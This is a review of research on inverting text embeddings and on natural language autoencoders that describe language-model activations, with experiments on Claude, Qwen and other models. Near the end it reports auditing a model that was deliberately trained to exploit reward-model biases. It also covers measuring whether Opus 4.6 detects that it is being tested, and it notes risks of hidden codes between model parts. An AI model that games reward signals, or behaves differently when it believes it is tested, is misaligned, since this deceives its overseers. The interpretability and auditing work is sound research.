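In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) ran a lighter version of the attack on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five corrections and one candidate per round. The attack recovered 47% of health-related instructions and 25% of general ones from OpenAI's newer text-embedding-3-small, compared with 15% and 11% from GTR-base. Health questions often start with the same phrases, such as "What are the symptoms of", which may make them easier to guess. The recovery rate therefore depends on how predictable the text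 is as well as on what the embedding contains.

Besides the vectors, every attack that *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares requires either access to the embedding model or a set of texts with their embeddings. Vec2Text also requires training new networks for each embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a method that avoids this training and still recovers the key meaning of texts.

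### Why a vector contains the whole prompt

For language models that predict the next token, the vector at the last position alone almost certainly determines the whole prompt. To prove this, Nikolaou and colleagues first show that for any two different prompts, at least one setting of the model's weights gives them different vectors. Because the vectors depend smoothly on the weights, randomly chosen weights then have zero probability of giving both prompts the same vector, just as a random point in a square has zero probability of lying on a given curve. Training starts from random weights, and gradient descent doesn't move them to a setting where the two vectors are the same.

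The proof has exceptions. Two prompts can share a vector if the model rounds its numbers to a few levels, or if two tokens have exactly the same embedding. But the team found no two prompts that shared a vector in billions of comparisons on six models.

Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers the text one token at a time, because the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. It tries tokens from the vocabulary in the first position until the vector matches, keeps the matching token, and moves on to the second. This requires the vectors at all positions, and they leave an efficient method for the last vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty to computation, since only one text can be correct.

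If one vector determines the whole prompt, it contains every fact about the prompt, including the number of commas. But as with a successful probe, recovering a fact from the vector doesn't show that the model uses that fact.

Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, considers it an open question how the recoverable information relates to the directions a model uses for prediction. In an experiment that shows the difficulty, Bell identified the 128 directions in a middle layer of Mistral-7B along which small changes affect the predictions most. Removing all 128 directions hardly changed the predictions, but keeping only those directions ruined the predictions. In GPT-2 models, the pattern was weaker or reversed.

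### Asking a language model what a vector represents

Descriptions might be more selective than a recovered text. The simplest methods take a model's final matrix, which normally scores the possible next tokens, and apply it to a vector from an earlier layer. This "logit lens" returns a ranked list of tokens. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that many concepts need more than one token. Given a sentence about an object whose gravity traps light, a related method listed "black", which could be part of "black hole" or "black coffee".

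Patchscopes and SelfIE insert an internal vector into a prompt and ask a language model to describe it. This takes little preparation, but the description may be wrong. Gong and colleagues cite earlier work in which familiar word associations overrode the information in the vector. Their method therefore generates candidate phrases, derives a vector for each, and ranks them by how well they match the original. They tested it on five models, using 2,400 prompts with an unstated intermediate concept. The better of two versions ranked that concept in the top ten 54.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method with a fixed list of candidates. Most failures happened because the right phrase was not among the candidates.

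Another approach trains a language model to answer questions about activations, such as which language the text is in. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this training requires activations for which researchers already know the answers. The question can also suggest an answer. When they rephrased questions to such models, scores shifted by about 10%.

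### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed the natural language autoencoder, which doesn't require questions about the activation it describes. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short English text instead of a list of feature strengths.

The system has two parts, both made from copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a prompt with an instruction to describe a vector and a placeholder token, whose embedding the software replaces with the activation h. The verbalizer then generates a description in four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, is a copy that ends at the layer h came from. It takes the description as input, and a learned linear step converts its vector at the last token into ĥ, an estimate of h.

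At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a vector from a middle layer in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would have to consider to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write each summary from the activation at the end of its snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

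The next stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no summaries. The verbalizer writes descriptions of new activations and gets a higher reward the closer ĥ is to h. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to reduce its error on the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from how it wrote after the warm start.

The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained:

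FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose there are two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructions are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), each has a squared error of 0.08, so the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84. The real systems typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

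This score can be high even if the descriptions are false or unreadable. Training could produce a private code between the two parts, and in some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the score rose. The team checked the finished systems for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

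### Two cases from Claude Opus 4.6

In the first case, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme before writing the line. Earlier work using other methods had found such planning in Claude Haiku 3.5.

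To test this, the team edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors. The researchers then took the difference Δ between the two and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

h + α ‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

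In a more direct test, the team replaced the whole activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited description. This didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The team suggests that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector did. But the behavior was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it with the public version of the model.

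The second case has stronger support. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

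According to the descriptions, the model suspected that the user's first language was not English. This led the team to suspect that someone might have translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This is good evidence because the examples exist whether or not the descriptions are accurate. It supports the claim that the model was inferring a language from subtle cues, but it is weaker evidence that the model was thinking about who the user was, since the same examples could teach it to switch languages without any such thought.

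### How often the descriptions are true

The team also measured how often the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's descriptions were right about the text the model was reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into separate claims and checked each against the text.

| Kind of claim | Example | True |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
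| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

False claims were usually related to the topic. For example, a description might name a historical source that was from the right dynasty but never mentioned in the text. Claims that reappeared in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing true claims from a description made the reconstruction worse than removing false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

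Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, recommends reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming findings with independent methods. The table supports both recommendations. Claims about themes were much more reliable than claims about details, but about a third of the theme claims were still false.

These error rates apply only to claims that someone can check against the text. Other claims, such as "the model suspects a trick", may be wrong more or less often.

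### False descriptions that reconstruct well

A replication on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, shows that the reconstruction score depends little on whether the descriptions are true. The researchers trained two autoencoders, one in the usual way and one with a warm start on false statements that they told Claude to write. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged what share of the claims in the resulting descriptions was plausible, meaning true of the text.

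| | Usual summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two systems reconstructed activations almost equally well, but one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning lowered the share of plausible claims in the system with the usual summaries.

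One likely reason is that a few correct words carry most of the useful information. Even when Claude made up everything else, it usually quoted the end of the text correctly. A version trained only on the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token, still reached 0.67. Similarly, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that with Qwen3-8B, a reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, reached 0.64.

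The false claims may also help the reconstructor if they vary systematically with the text. For example, if a system always calls recipes "naval history", the reconstructor could learn that the phrase means recipes.

Training does remove some kinds of false content. In another run, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer dropped this sentence within the first 12% of reinforcement learning, probably because a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping to identify the activation. A false claim that varies with the text can help identify the activation, so training is less likely to remove it.

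The replication used a small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's setup for that model, so its low rates of plausible claims may not apply to larger models. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder made many more true claims, even though it explained less of the variance (0.61). Users therefore can't tell from reconstruction scores which of two autoencoders describes activations more truthfully.

### Identifying a vector and explaining it

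Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem would remain even if the descriptions were right about the text. In their example, a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second explains what it does. If the reconstructor needs only the first part, replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would not change the score.

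They acknowledge that an explanation can affect the reconstruction. But training rewards an explanation for moving ĥ closer to h, and a false explanation with similar wording might do that equally well. They also point out that when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the effect of removing single claims, they removed only claims about the text.

Other work confirms that the descriptions are good at identifying vectors. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. They combined activations for single words, as in "king" − "man" + "woman", and checked whether the description contained the word that completes the analogy ("queen"). At the position of the word itself, the description contained the answer 80% to 87% of the time, and it almost never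 mentioned the subtracted word. The verbalizer must have used the vector, because there was no text containing the answer for it to summarize. The experiment didn't test whether the verbalizer can explain what a vector does.

Anthropic's advice to check explanations with independent methods is sound, but Šekrst and Geld object that such methods are least available for the explanations that matter most. Researchers can check an explanation about a rhyme by changing the rhyme, and can search training data for mistranslated prompts, but they can't directly check whether a model believes it is being tested or is hiding a goal.

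Anthropic's researchers have used the descriptions to estimate how often a model detects that it is being tested. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 identified the situation as a test in 26% of cases, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The figure generally fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. It also rose when they pushed the model's activations toward a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it.

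Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that merely tracks artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would behave the same way. This is a good objection to calling the activation a belief. But developers can still use the measure to compare how artificial different versions of a test look to the model.

They mainly propose testing a sample of explanations by intervention. An auditor would edit the explanation, check whether the reconstructed vector changes, and use the difference to steer the model, as in the rhyme experiment. Passing this test gives an explanation much better support, but one that fails could still be right, since the rhyme edit failed about half the time despite other evidence of planning. They also recommend presenting identifying and explanatory claims separately, and treating the error rate for checkable claims as the minimum error rate for the others.

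Researchers can also check an answer by testing on a model in which they have planted a hidden motive. Anthropic used a version of Haiku 3.5 that exploited what it had learned about the biases of the systems that score AI answers. An AI auditor without access to the training data found this motive 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools.

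That is a substantial improvement, though the auditor still failed in most runs. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the model with the secret, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights and not from the activation. The difference matters to someone who wants to know what a particular activation represents, but not to an auditor, because either source reveals what the model has learned.

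### When descriptions reveal more than the text

Bazzani and Mossing tested how much the descriptions add for a reader who already has the text. They removed documents that gave away the answer, then had Qwen3-8B infer a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. With almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations from four to eight places in the document than when given the document itself.

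This suggests that the activations contain information that Qwen can't readily output when prompted. But the verbalizer was also trained on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, and may have picked up a tendency to comment on style and period. Training a copy of Qwen to write the same summaries directly from the text would show how much of the improvement comes from this tendency.

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen when given only the text, so asking a stronger model is a better way to find out when a book was written. The descriptions are more useful for learning what information Qwen itself has extracted from the text, and for auditing the strongest models, for which there is no stronger model to ask.

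The descriptions worked less well for questions about why a model gave an answer. In one test, Qwen answered multiple-choice questions in which a symbol marked the correct option, except in the last question, where it marked a wrong one. The descriptions had to show whether the symbol had caused Qwen's mistake or whether Qwen would have made it anyway. Performance improved early in training, but neither longer training nor changes to the method improved it further. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did not help predict whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behavior. A lender who wants to know whether "maternity leave" affected a model's decision should still remove the phrase and run the model again.

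Longer training can make descriptions less useful. Scores for identifying a book's period and the technique behind a math answer rose at first, then fell while reconstruction kept improving. This fits the argument that the reconstruction score rewards something other than a good explanation.

Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training stage in which Claude Opus 4.8, acting as a judge, rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate, with little harm to most other results. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims, mainly because they became vague. The judge could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation, so the reward doesn't directly improve explanations of what the model is doing.

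### One layer of a language model

A standard natural language autoencoder reads the activation at one position and one layer, so it can miss information elsewhere. In the hidden-motive test, the autoencoder that revealed the motive read a layer just before the middle of the model. Descriptions from autoencoders that read a layer two thirds of the way through included some of the model's specific biases but not the general motive. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once, which made it better at detecting information from early layers.

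Running and training the verbalizer also take a lot of computation. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. In training for the open model Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

The results also don't carry over directly to finished text embeddings, such as those in a search engine. An embedding model that doesn't write text can't describe its own vectors, and each vector represents a whole document instead of one step in predicting the next word. *ctELM* (2026) trains language models to decode finished embeddings of clinical trials.

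A search engine user usually already has the document, so a description that only identifies its embedding would add little. A useful description would have to explain why the document matched a query. One could test this explanation by editing the description, rebuilding the embedding from it, and checking whether the document moves up or down in the search results as predicted.
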